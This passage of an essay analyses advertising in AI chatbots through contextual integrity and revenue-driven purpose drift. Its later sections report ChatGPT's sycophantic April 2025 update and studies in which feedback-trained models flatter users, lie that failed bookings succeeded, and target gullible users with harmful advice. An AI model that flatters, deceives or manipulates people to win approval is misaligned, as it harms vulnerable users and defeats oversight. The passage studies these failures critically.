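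The type of information may also change if the company stores a prediction that the user will soon want antacids. People seem to care how far ahead such predictions reach. In a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, summarised in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), participants considered flows of AI-generated information about them more appropriate when the information concerned the present or near future than the distant future.

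If the norms of health advice apply, the ad appears to breach them, and the company has to justify it. Its best argument is that ads pay for free advice, which helps people who cannot afford paid advice. This is a good argument for showing ads, but not for choosing them based on symptoms, because the company could show the same person an ad for luggage or show ads only outside health conversations. The ad also fits poorly with the purpose of health care, because someone with three weeks of chest pain may need a doctor more than an antacid, yet the company earns money if they click on the antacid ad.

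A mattress ad beside a question about which mattress to buy is much easier to justify under the same procedure. The user is already shopping, and shoppers expect sellers to respond to what they say they want. Contextual integrity is therefore compatible with some advertising in chatbots, but it supports a rule that keeps ads away from health conversations and gives a reason to worry if a company later relaxes that rule.

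Memory makes the problem worse. If the company stores the symptom and uses it two months later to choose an ad in a conversation about holidays, it has taken the information out of the setting in which the user shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), a paper on AI memory, points out that the user may have volunteered the information and even switched the memory feature on. The company then collected and stored the information properly, but breached the terms of sharing by using it in a different setting.

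### What a promise about advertisers leaves open

OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not see users' conversations limits who receives them, but leaves open the terms on which they are shared, which the theory calls the transmission principle. OpenAI itself may therefore still use the conversations to choose ads.

A doctor could keep a similar promise never to show patients' records to drug companies, while taking money from those companies to hand their leaflets to patients with the relevant illnesses. The companies would learn nothing about any patient, but many patients would still feel that the doctor had misused what they said. They would want a promise about what the doctor uses the records for, and a stricter promise about who sees them would not reassure them. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a promise to use what people type only to answer them.

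Promises about who receives user data are still worth having, but companies do not always keep them. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) measured what trackers, the outside code that websites use for advertising and statistics, collect on AI chat sites. Several sites said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share user data for targeted advertising, but advertising and analytics trackers on those sites collected context from conversations. The companies probably installed the trackers as they would on an ordinary website, where trackers record things like page views and clicks. On a chat site, those signals can reveal what a conversation is about.

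### What ChatGPT users judge appropriate

If contextual integrity describes how people think, they should care who receives their chats and why. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a survey experiment with 300 Americans who used ChatGPT.

Each participant read 30 vignettes, which were short descriptions of somebody sharing the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The researchers varied seven details at random:

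- who received the conversations, such as a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company
- where the recipient was based
- the purpose, such as training AI models, fighting terrorism or personalising advertising
- which conversations they were, for example those about health
- whether the user had been asked for consent beforehand, merely informed, or told nothing
- whether the conversations were anonymised
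- whether software had removed identifying details

Participants rated each vignette from 0 to 100 for how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them, giving 9,000 judgements on each scale. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the ratings with the others held constant.

Only the last three made a detectable difference to the appropriateness rating. Telling users nothing lowered it by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent, leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2.0, and failing to anonymise lowered it by 1.4. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference. Personalised advertising scored only 0.7 points below improving users' experience with AI, well within the margin of error.

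These are small effects on a 100-point scale. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, and even a vignette with all three safeguards, in which a hospital received the chats to improve users' experience, scored about 41. The sharing looked less bad with safeguards but still not acceptable. Consent also mattered less than the headline result suggests. Participants gave almost the same ratings whether they read that they had been asked or only informed, so they objected to not being told.

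Tran and colleagues conclude that people apply the same baseline expectations to all sharing of chatbot data and put procedure ahead of the recipient's trustworthiness. This is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, which predicts that people will answer differently about sharing with a hospital and with an insurer. The finding calls for caution, though, because the vignettes always gave the details in the same order. The three that mattered came in the last three sentences, where somebody reading their twentieth vignette might be most likely to notice them. The sample also had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the country does.

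A bigger limitation for advertising in ChatGPT is that every vignette described sharing with somebody else, so the survey did not test what people think when OpenAI uses their conversations itself. The closest evidence is a separate question about whether people would let their chat history be used to improve product recommendations. The average answer was 46.9, just short of neutral, with wide disagreement.

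Of the participants, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than emails or social media posts but less so than text messages and phone calls. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. On average, participants also doubted that their chats would stay private. People are evidently willing to tell a chatbot things they do not want it to pass on, as they do with doctors.

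### Which context is a chatbot in?

Recipients and purposes may also have made so little difference because people have not yet settled what kind of conversation they are having with a chatbot. Purposes do seem to matter in schools, where the roles are old and familiar. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 high-school students about educational software, and Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the students judged uses of their data mainly by purpose. The students were also happier for parents to see their data than for classmates to see it.

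Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, turns this into an objection to the whole theory. Some technologies disrupt social norms and values so severely that an evaluator has no settled norms to compare them with. The evaluator then borrows norms from a similar context, and the choice of context can decide the result. Nissenbaum compared web searches with searches in a library, where librarians keep people's records strictly confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. Prégent replies that newspapers, television and the Yellow Pages are also public sources of information. If Nissenbaum had compared search engines with those, tracking searches might not have counted as a departure from any norm.

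A chatbot can also be compared with either a doctor or a search engine. A company that chooses ads based on users' symptoms has breached the terms of sharing if its chatbot is like a doctor, but has done something people have put up with for decades if it is like a search engine. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis expects companies to win arguments over such comparisons in court, because they can pay for better lawyers and experts. The comparisons can also have odd results. Diamantis had to show a driver's licence to get a library card, so treating Google as a library might mean that it may demand identification before each search.

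Nissenbaum conceded in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that it is sometimes impossible to find the relevant entrenched norms, but said that other theories of privacy do no better in those cases. A theory based on consent can do better, because it gives a clear answer when a company never disclosed what it was doing, however new the technology.

The "lacuna" in the current procedure is a better reply. If no norm covers a flow, the evaluator can skip borrowing one and go straight to the second stage, which considers the interests and values at stake. Prégent doubts that this helps, because people also disagree about values. One person may think that American health care exists to cure the sick, while another looks at how it works and sees a market that values speed and efficiency. An evaluator who chooses a lenient comparison will also never reach the second stage.

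But the choice of context for the symptom is less open than this suggests. Nissenbaum argues that a bank's customers can expect the same rules online, by phone or at a branch, because they are doing the same thing each time. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain wants health advice, just as they would if they rang a nurse. Choosing the context by the conversation instead of the product works whenever the conversation has a familiar counterpart. It works less well for someone who talks to an AI companion every night, because no human relationship is quite like that, and Prégent's objection is strong in that case.

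### Norms that give way

Even where a norm exists, a company may be able to change it by spreading a practice slowly enough that people get used to it and their expectations shift. The practice then conforms to the norm it created. Under the procedure that Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe, the analysis ends once a practice conforms, so nobody asks whether the practice is good. Diamantis compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and argues that mistakes in court would make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly forbids a practice, the company can change it slightly and try again, but if a judge wrongly allows it, people adjust and the mistake becomes the new standard.

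Nissenbaum acknowledged this problem in her 2010 book, writing that the theory appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that contexts and their norms would be robust enough to prevent such shifts. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for a more deliberate version of the problem, in which companies shape users' expectations, for example with misleading designs, so that a questionable data flow looks normal. Apthorpe recommended also checking whether the company needs the data for its stated purpose, a test that does not depend on what users have come to expect.

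Early evidence on how quickly norms about chatbots weaken is mildly reassuring. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used chatbots with and without personalisation. Those whose chatbot remembered them did not become significantly more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI than the control group, and they became slightly less inclined to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. However, the study tested the effects of personalisation, not of years of gradually expanding advertising.

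The survey by Tran and colleagues suggests something similar. Participants did not expect their chats to stay private, but they still judged it inappropriate to share them. Because people can expect a practice they disapprove of, a company cannot prove that a norm has changed by showing that the practice no longer surprises users.

An evaluator can also limit the damage by judging every change against the expectations people had at one fixed date. Sweden's surveillance powers grew because legislators measured each step against the one before. If an evaluator instead compares a chatbot's ad rules with what people expected when they began using it, ten small changes count as one large change. The company then has to justify that change, though norms sometimes change for good reasons and the choice of date remains open to dispute.

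### Building the theory into assistants

Computer scientists like contextual integrity because its five parameters seem checkable by a machine. The idea of automating this check predates chatbots. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the parameters to the documents an AI system may retrieve, traces the idea to Barth and colleagues, who translated privacy laws into formal logic.

More recent work concerns AI agents, which must decide what to reveal when they act on a user's behalf. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, had assistants fill in web forms with a user's personal information. People had marked which details were appropriate for each form, and the assistants did well when the researchers prompted them to reason in terms of contextual integrity. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) builds this reasoning into the agent's planning,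 so that the agent considers who will receive what before it acts. Without such help, agents still leak information by including more than the task requires, as *Capable but Careless* (2026) found in tests of agents that operate a computer.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that this field uses the theory's vocabulary without its substance. They examined nine works on language models, including an earlier version of the form-filling study. Seven specified all five parameters, but eight replaced the theory's idea of privacy with another one, such as secrecy, compliance with the law or sharing as little as possible. All nine used laws, written policies or people's preferences in place of norms, and none mentioned the second stage of evaluation. The works also failed to account for how a model's answers can change when somebody rewords the question or reorders the options.

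The charge is fair on the theory, and it also applies to the ChatGPT survey, because 300 people's ratings are preferences and not yet norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not consider the nine works useless. An assistant that reveals only what a form needs is better than one that reveals everything, whatever its designers call the principle. They want researchers to say that the theory inspired their systems, not that the systems preserve privacy as the theory defines it.

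These tools have a more basic limit in addressing purpose drift, because they mostly control what an assistant reveals to outsiders, such as a website or an employer, on the user's behalf. If the company that runs the assistant uses a conversation to choose an ad, the assistant may have revealed nothing to anyone, so it could still pass every one of these tests.

### Changes that move no information

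Some drift involves no new flow of information. Suppose a company hires people to compare pairs of answers, trains its chatbot on their preference for warm and flattering ones, and uses the visit counts it has always kept to release the version that brings the most users back. The chatbot becomes a different product, even though no one new receives users' conversations and the company uses their words for no new purpose.

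Contextual integrity applies to part of this if the company trains on users' own conversations. Slingshot AI tuned Ash on signals that included return visits, and one could argue that a person who types something to get support has not agreed to let the company learn from it how to bring people back. But this objection concerns only the data, so it would no longer apply if the company switched to paid raters, even if the resulting system flattered users just as much.

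Function creep fits this case better, because it concerns what a system is supposed to do rather than where information goes. But when a chatbot's stated purpose is too broad to judge it by, evaluators can use contextual integrity as the standard instead. An evaluator needs both theories to catch both the antacid ad and the flattery.

The two kinds of change can also reinforce each other. Register and colleagues argue that people may disclose more to chatbots that seem human, especially once they have something like a relationship with them. A company that makes its chatbot warmer to improve retention may therefore learn more about its users' health, money and marriages, even if it has no plans to use the information. If it later decides to sell advertising, it will have much more personal information to use.

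## The argument that revenue pressure changes a product's purpose

A chatbot can drift from warmth to advertising in this way without anybody ever deciding to change what it is for. The argument that revenue pressure tends to produce such drift has four premises:

1. The company's income or funding depends on how many people use the product and how often they return.
2. Its teams choose between versions of the product by measured use.
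3. Reusing features and data that the company already has is cheaper than building new ones.
4. Users can hardly see what the reuse costs them.

If all four premises are true, drift is likely, though not certain, unless a boundary stops it. Drift doesn't require greed or dishonesty. A company only has to keep releasing the version with the better numbers and finding new uses for what it already owns. The premises don't establish how fast the drift will be or whether users will end up worse off.

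### Income depends on use

In *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), an email thread that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google, the search executive Nick Fox explained the link between use and revenue by comparing the company to a widget factory. The factory's revenue is the price of a widget times the number of widgets. At Google, the ads team worked on the price, and the search team was responsible for the quantity, since every search is another chance to show an ad. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that carries ads.

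Subscriptions are the obvious objection to this argument, since people cancel products that don't help them and heavy users of a flat-price plan cost the company money. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gives the American price of ChatGPT Go as $8 a month. If each reply cost the company one cent (an invented figure), a subscriber who sent 30 messages a day would cost it about $9 a month. The company would then make the most money from subscribers who keep paying but seldom use the product.

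The objection has merit, especially as business customers, who also reward efficiency, now bring in over half of OpenAI's revenue, according to JRJ's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). But Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that just over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, while more than 1 billion use it every week, so roughly nine users in ten have no subscription to cancel. Go also carries ads, so OpenAI can earn money from a subscriber's extra conversations instead of only paying for them, which weakens the incentive that made the flat-price plan reassuring.

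### Measured use decides between versions

Tests by Meta and Slingshot AI show that chatbot companies choose between versions this way, at least in part. The best defence of the practice is that people return to things that help them, so a company that releases whatever brings people back will mostly release improvements.

Shashi Thakur, another Google search executive, asked colleagues to imagine search as a mall. Each store is a task the user wants to finish, each product they look at is a search, and each purchase is a click on an ad. Thakur's team wanted people to visit the mall often but get through each store quickly. That could mean fewer searches and ad clicks per visit, but the team hoped it would bring more visits over the years. If Thakur was right, the number of people who come back is a much better guide to quality than the number of searches, which can fall for a while even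 when the product improves.

The same thread shows the limits of this defence. Google's finance staff wanted the search team to add a few million daily users to its targets, a tiny change to a figure of 1.85 billion. Thakur refused because there was no "knob to tune" that would deliver a precise number. The team could improve search and hope that people came back, but it could not fine-tune daily users "unless we hack engagement". Three months earlier, Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, had written in *Wired* (2018), an email about a magazine article, that growth was the right aim but benefit to users should come first. He gave excessive notifications as an example of what to avoid.

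Return visits are decent evidence that a product is useful as long as the company only tracks them. They become weaker evidence once someone has promised a particular number by the end of the quarter, because the quickest ways to reach that number don't require a better product.

### Reuse is cheap

A company that has stored years of conversations has already paid to collect them, so each further use costs little. Existing experiments also cost little to reuse. In May 2019, Jerry Dischler (2019), a senior ads executive at Google, asked for links to experiments so the ads team could work out how "the existing work" affected revenue. Some of these experiments were already running in search and in Chrome, Google's web browser, so nobody had to build a new product to answer his question.

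OpenAI describes starting its ad platform "from the ground up", and it needed an auction, sales tools and tens of thousands of advertisers, none of which are needed to answer questions. But it already had the conversations that make the ads valuable, and most of the expense comes at the start. Once a company has a working ad platform, it can feed it another kind of data for far less than the platform cost. If expense is what limits the reuse of data, later uses should therefore come faster than the first.

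### Users can hardly see the cost

Someone who sees an ad under an answer can judge the ad, but can't see which old conversation led to it or what a model trained towards other targets would have answered. OpenAI's update on its ad tests (March 2026) reported no effect on its measures of users' trust and said that few people were dismissing the ads. The company took this as a reason to expand the tests to other countries. These results are weak evidence either way, because they would look the same whether the ads were harmless or did harm that nobody noticed.

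Companies have reason to fear bad publicity, since journalists, rivals and former employees may spot what users miss. Publicity sometimes gets a decision reversed quickly. Crisis Text Line ended its arrangement with Loris three days after Politico reported it, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days.

Publicity has had less effect on ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic mocked them in Super Bowl commercials and many users were furious, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. Yet less than 200 days after launch, OpenAI announced that the ads were bringing in $1 billion a year at their current rate. Publicity seems to work best when the change is easy to undo and little income depends on it. It also depends on somebody finding out about the change. Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising for about five years before it disclosed the practice.

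### Web search as a historical test

Web search faced these pressures two decades before chatbots did. It is free, advertising pays for it, and people ask it questions they would not ask a neighbour. The best-known warning came from Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, in the paper that introduced their search engine, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). They wrote in an appendix that the goals of advertising "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users". When somebody typed "cellular phone" into their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold phone ads would have had trouble defending that result to its advertisers. Brin and Page expected ad-funded search engines to favour advertisers, and expected the bias to be hard to detect because even experts struggle to evaluate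 a search engine.

Google went on to sell ads anyway, but it kept its search and ads teams separate. In *For What It's Worth* (2007), John Battelle reprinted the appendix on his blog and complained of the "increasing creep" in the number of ads among Google's results. But more ads on the page do not show that the search results themselves had got worse, or that the separation between the teams had failed.

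The antitrust exhibits are better evidence, because they show the separation under revenue pressure. In early 2019 Google's search revenue was running behind forecast. On 5 February Dischler and a colleague declared an internal emergency, a "code yellow". In their message, preserved in *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), they partly blamed slow growth in searches and asked the search and Chrome teams to help find the cause. Dischler asked recipients not to share it, partly because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. The emergency would end only once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the ads team's planned launches were on track.

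Meanwhile, the search executives were arguing about a goal of raising commercial searches, the kind that attract ads, by 2% that year. Thakur wrote that the founders had had "a good reason" for separating search from ads. Fox pointed out that search was the company's main source of revenue and that revenue was weak, and wondered whether such requests were now part of the job. On 6 February Gomes replied that they were "getting too close to the money". Gomes was willing to help investigate why searches had fallen, but not to help make up lost revenue.

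The emails show that a shortfall in ad income led to pressure on the search team within days. The pressure came through usage targets, as the argument predicts. Nobody in the thread proposed rigging the results. The company did remove the 2% figure from its published goals, but the search team had not won the dispute. According to Thakur, a colleague had asked for the removal for fear that a leak would raise investors' expectations. By late April, Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a presentation on the company's objectives, listed Gomes and the head of ads, Prabhakar Raghavan, among the owners of a shared goal to improve search for people who wanted to buy something.

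The emails do not show that Google worsened or reordered its results to earn more. Government lawyers picked the emails to support a case, and the public versions leave out key figures, including the size of the loss. Some lines also sound worse than they are. Dischler wrote in May that the ads team was "neutral to mechanism" as long as the company reversed the loss. This left the search team free to choose a method that helped users, though it could also mean that any trick would do.

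Google responded that its unpaid results "are not affected by our ads systems" or by the ads shown beside them, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). This may well be true, and nothing in the emails contradicts it. But Gomes was worried that ad revenue had begun to set the search team's goals, and Google's response doesn't address that. A company can keep advertisers away from every result while its need for ad income decides what the people who build the product work towards. OpenAI's promise of answer independence doesn't address this problem either.

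Search is an imperfect guide to chatbots. Google had about 90% of the market, so dissatisfied users had few good alternatives, whereas someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to a rival in a minute. That should make chatbot companies more careful. But Google was very profitable in 2019, and a few weak weeks still caused an emergency.

### OpenAI's finances and its "last resort"

OpenAI is under much greater financial strain. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock paid to staff.

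Revenue growth then stalled. Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January, while it tries to raise money from investors and prepares to list its shares in 2027. In response to reports of the slowdown, a spokesman said that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The finance chief, Sarah Friar, put advertising revenue at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) warns that this may be a seasonal peak.

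At Harvard in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hated ads, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that he thought of them as "a last resort". His reason, as quoted by SmarterX, was that ads put a company's incentives somewhat at odds with its users'. Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* traces how his position changed. In March 2025 he preferred a 2% commission on purchases made through ChatGPT's research tool. By the middle of the year he was "not totally against" ads and liked Instagram's, though he also felt that Google's search had degraded. Later he said that there was probably an ad product that would leave users better off. OpenAI announced its first ad tests in January 2026, and Storyboard18 reports that Altman cited the cost of computing and the many users who prefer not to pay.

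Landymore calls this the betrayal of a core promise, which goes too far. Altman had called ads a last resort, which implies he might have to use them, and he had declined to rule them out. But OpenAI did not present ads as a last resort when it adopted them. In its announcement, it called its subscription and business sides "already strong" and described ads as one part of a diverse set of revenues. It responded to the conflict of incentives that had troubled Altman in 2024 by setting rules for its ads.

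Altman's change of opinion about ads fits the argument well, but the timing alone can't prove that money caused it. He says Instagram showed him that ads could be useful, and people do change their minds for such reasons. His explanation is less convincing, though, because his opinion changed just as the company needed the income.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on 9 February 2026, the month the ads appeared. She had spent two years working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a New York Times essay explaining her decision, she accepted that models are expensive and that ads are not wrong in themselves. But people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she worried that advertising built on this archive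 could manipulate them. She compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* emphasises that she did not trust the company to keep its promises.

These outlets report Hitzig's reasons as a forecast, not as an accusation that OpenAI had already broken a rule. Her forecast deserves more weight than an outsider's because she had seen from the inside how the company set its prices, but nobody could have confirmed it in the week the ads began.

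### Ads as the price of free access

OpenAI defends its ads mainly by arguing that they widen access. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Friar said that the company's mission was to benefit humanity and not only the people "who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). The company also says that ad income lets it give free users more generous limits. This argument is serious because eight dollars a month is a lot for many people outside the United States, and a good assistant may be worth most to those who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer. Hitzig shares this concern and, in a passage that Tangermann quotes in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*, asks whether anyone can design structures that avoid both excluding people and manipulating them.

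The access argument is compatible with all four premises. If ads pay for free use, then OpenAI's income depends on how many people use ChatGPT and how often, which is the first premise. The dispute is over whether the resulting drift is bad, and many free users might reasonably decide that free use is worth seeing a mattress ad.

So far, however, advertisers are paying for only a small part of it. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion in a year, and $3 billion of ad income is about 7% of that. The loss includes much more than the expense of serving free users, such as the development of new models, but investors are covering most of it for now, and they expect a return. With more than a billion weekly users, $3 billion is less than $3 per user. The forecast OpenAI gave investors for 2030 works out to about $36. To earn twelve times as much from each person, the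 company will probably need to show more ads or use more knowledge about each user to choose them, and the access argument can justify either change as easily as it justified the first ad.

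## When user approval becomes a training target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising did not cause the change, but OpenAI already judged new versions partly by how well people liked them and how often they came back. The update is an unusually well-documented example of how users' approval can change what a chatbot is tuned to do, because OpenAI published a post-mortem and its employees later gave The New York Times their own account.

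### How the April update reached users

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. One of them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected because the company had until then cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

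Engineers prepared many slightly different candidates for the April update. They picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested those with some users. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH combined several changes, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a different use of memory, and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

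Before a launch, the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, chats with the candidate in what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The Model Spec already included a rule against flattering people, as Fortune pointed out, but a written rule does little if nobody measures whether the model follows it. OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

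Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, by OpenAI's own account, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

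That earlier version, a late March update that staff called GG, was sycophantic too. In March, OpenAI's leaders had received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Sam Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates, which would include both GG and HH, had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

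So the rollback removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with one that had drifted in the same direction. A rollback works well for a single bad update but much less well against drift over several updates, because the version it restores may have drifted too.

### A training error and a launch decision

OpenAI describes a training error in which it added a signal that is often useful, misjudged how the signal would combine with other changes, and trusted its test results over its testers' doubts. It does not say that it set out to maximise use, and the employees did not accuse it of that. They said the teams that analysed HH found that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

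OpenAI wrote that the people who tried the model liked it. According to the employees, the A/B tests also showed that users were more likely to return each day with HH. OpenAI did not mention this result, which connects the episode to the company's growth.

The accounts also differ over whether the company was warned. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees describe a Slack channel about this problem. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI also says that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and a discussion on Slack is not a formal finding. If so, the company had the warning but no procedure that required anyone to act on it, which is a little worse than missing the problem.

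HH flattered people because of a training error, but OpenAI chose to release it. The people who made that decision had seen the test results and heard the doubts, and they picked the version with the better numbers. This is how drift would happen if the argument about revenue pressure is right. The vibe check was supposed to be a boundary, but it didn't stop the release. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call".

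A few days before the post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The aim is sensible, but the result depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Returning the next day is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and HH did better on that too. If OpenAI judges long-term satisfaction by whether people keep returning, it could reward the same flattery over a longer period.

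### How a small change in weight picks a different winner

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan that will lose money. A company scores possible replies on quality and on approval, each from 0 to 1. An accurate reply, which explains the losses, scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. The total reward gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w:

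Accurate reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply wins when 0.6 + 0.3w is greater than 0.8 − 0.3w, which happens once w exceeds one third.

| Weight on approval (w) | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The totals barely change between 0.30 and 0.40, but a different answer scores highest. Over many rounds of training, even a narrow lead can change how the model usually answers.

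In the same example, changes that look fine separately can go wrong together. Suppose the company starts with eight parts quality to two parts approval, so w is 0.20. Two teams each propose a change that adds one and a half parts of approval. Either change alone raises w to about 0.30, and the accurate reply still scores higher. Together they raise w to about 0.38, and the flattering reply scores higher. Quality's share of the reward has fallen from 80% to about 62%, though nobody decided to make quality matter less.

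An A/B test that asks people which version they prefer measures only approval, as in the last row of the table, so it can't reveal that training gave approval too much weight. OpenAI used approval both to train HH and to choose it, so the selection step could not correct the training step.

The example makes training on approval look worse than it has to be, because it leaves out a third reply that explains the losses kindly and suggests a way to fix them. If that reply scored 0.8 on quality and 0.85 on approval, it would beat the flattering one as long as w was below 0.8. Users' ratings can therefore make a chatbot better if some reply is both honest and welcome, and training finds it. When the honest answer is simply bad news, there may be no such reply.

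### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the main training target. The researchers took a small Meta model that already had safety training and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the model answered the simulated users, they rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

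The team tried four settings: therapy-like conversations, a booking service, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. Serious problems appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged simulated clients who wanted to use drugs or commit violence, because those clients gave encouragement a thumbs-up. When the booking software failed, the assistant told users that their bookings had gone through, and the users had no way to check.

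A model would be expected to learn to give bad advice if every user rewarded it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rewarded good advice and a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, who rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background details and gave them harmful advice, while treating everybody else properly.

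An A/B test measures the average response across a whole group, so it could easily miss harm to one user in fifty. Standard sycophancy tests also missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The obvious remedies also fell short. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking service, though, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

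Williams and colleagues also explain why users' ratings may be riskier than paid raters' ratings, though both groups can be fooled. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A user's messages give the model information about that user, so training can also reward tricks that work on only one kind of person.

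The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what they would reward. The researchers concede that one setting was unrealistic. OpenAI also combined ratings with many other signals, whereas the assistant in these experiments had little else to learn from. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often a commercial chatbot will learn to target vulnerable people. But they do give good reason to doubt that adding a sycophancy test to the launch process is enough. Such a test would probably have caught HH, which flattered nearly everyone, but it could miss a model that flatters only a few people.

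### Models tuned to win an audience

A company might also want approval from people other than its chatbot's users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of texts, and the researchers trained the models on the preferred texts. A separate model then checked the texts for falsehoods and other problems.

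The most dramatic result came from Qwen's social media posts. After the model was trained on the audience's choices and comments, its posts won 57.5% of contests against the original version's, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The paper reports this as an increase of 188.6%, which is correct but makes about three extra posts in a hundred sound like a larger change. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, with a win rate of 52.4%, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

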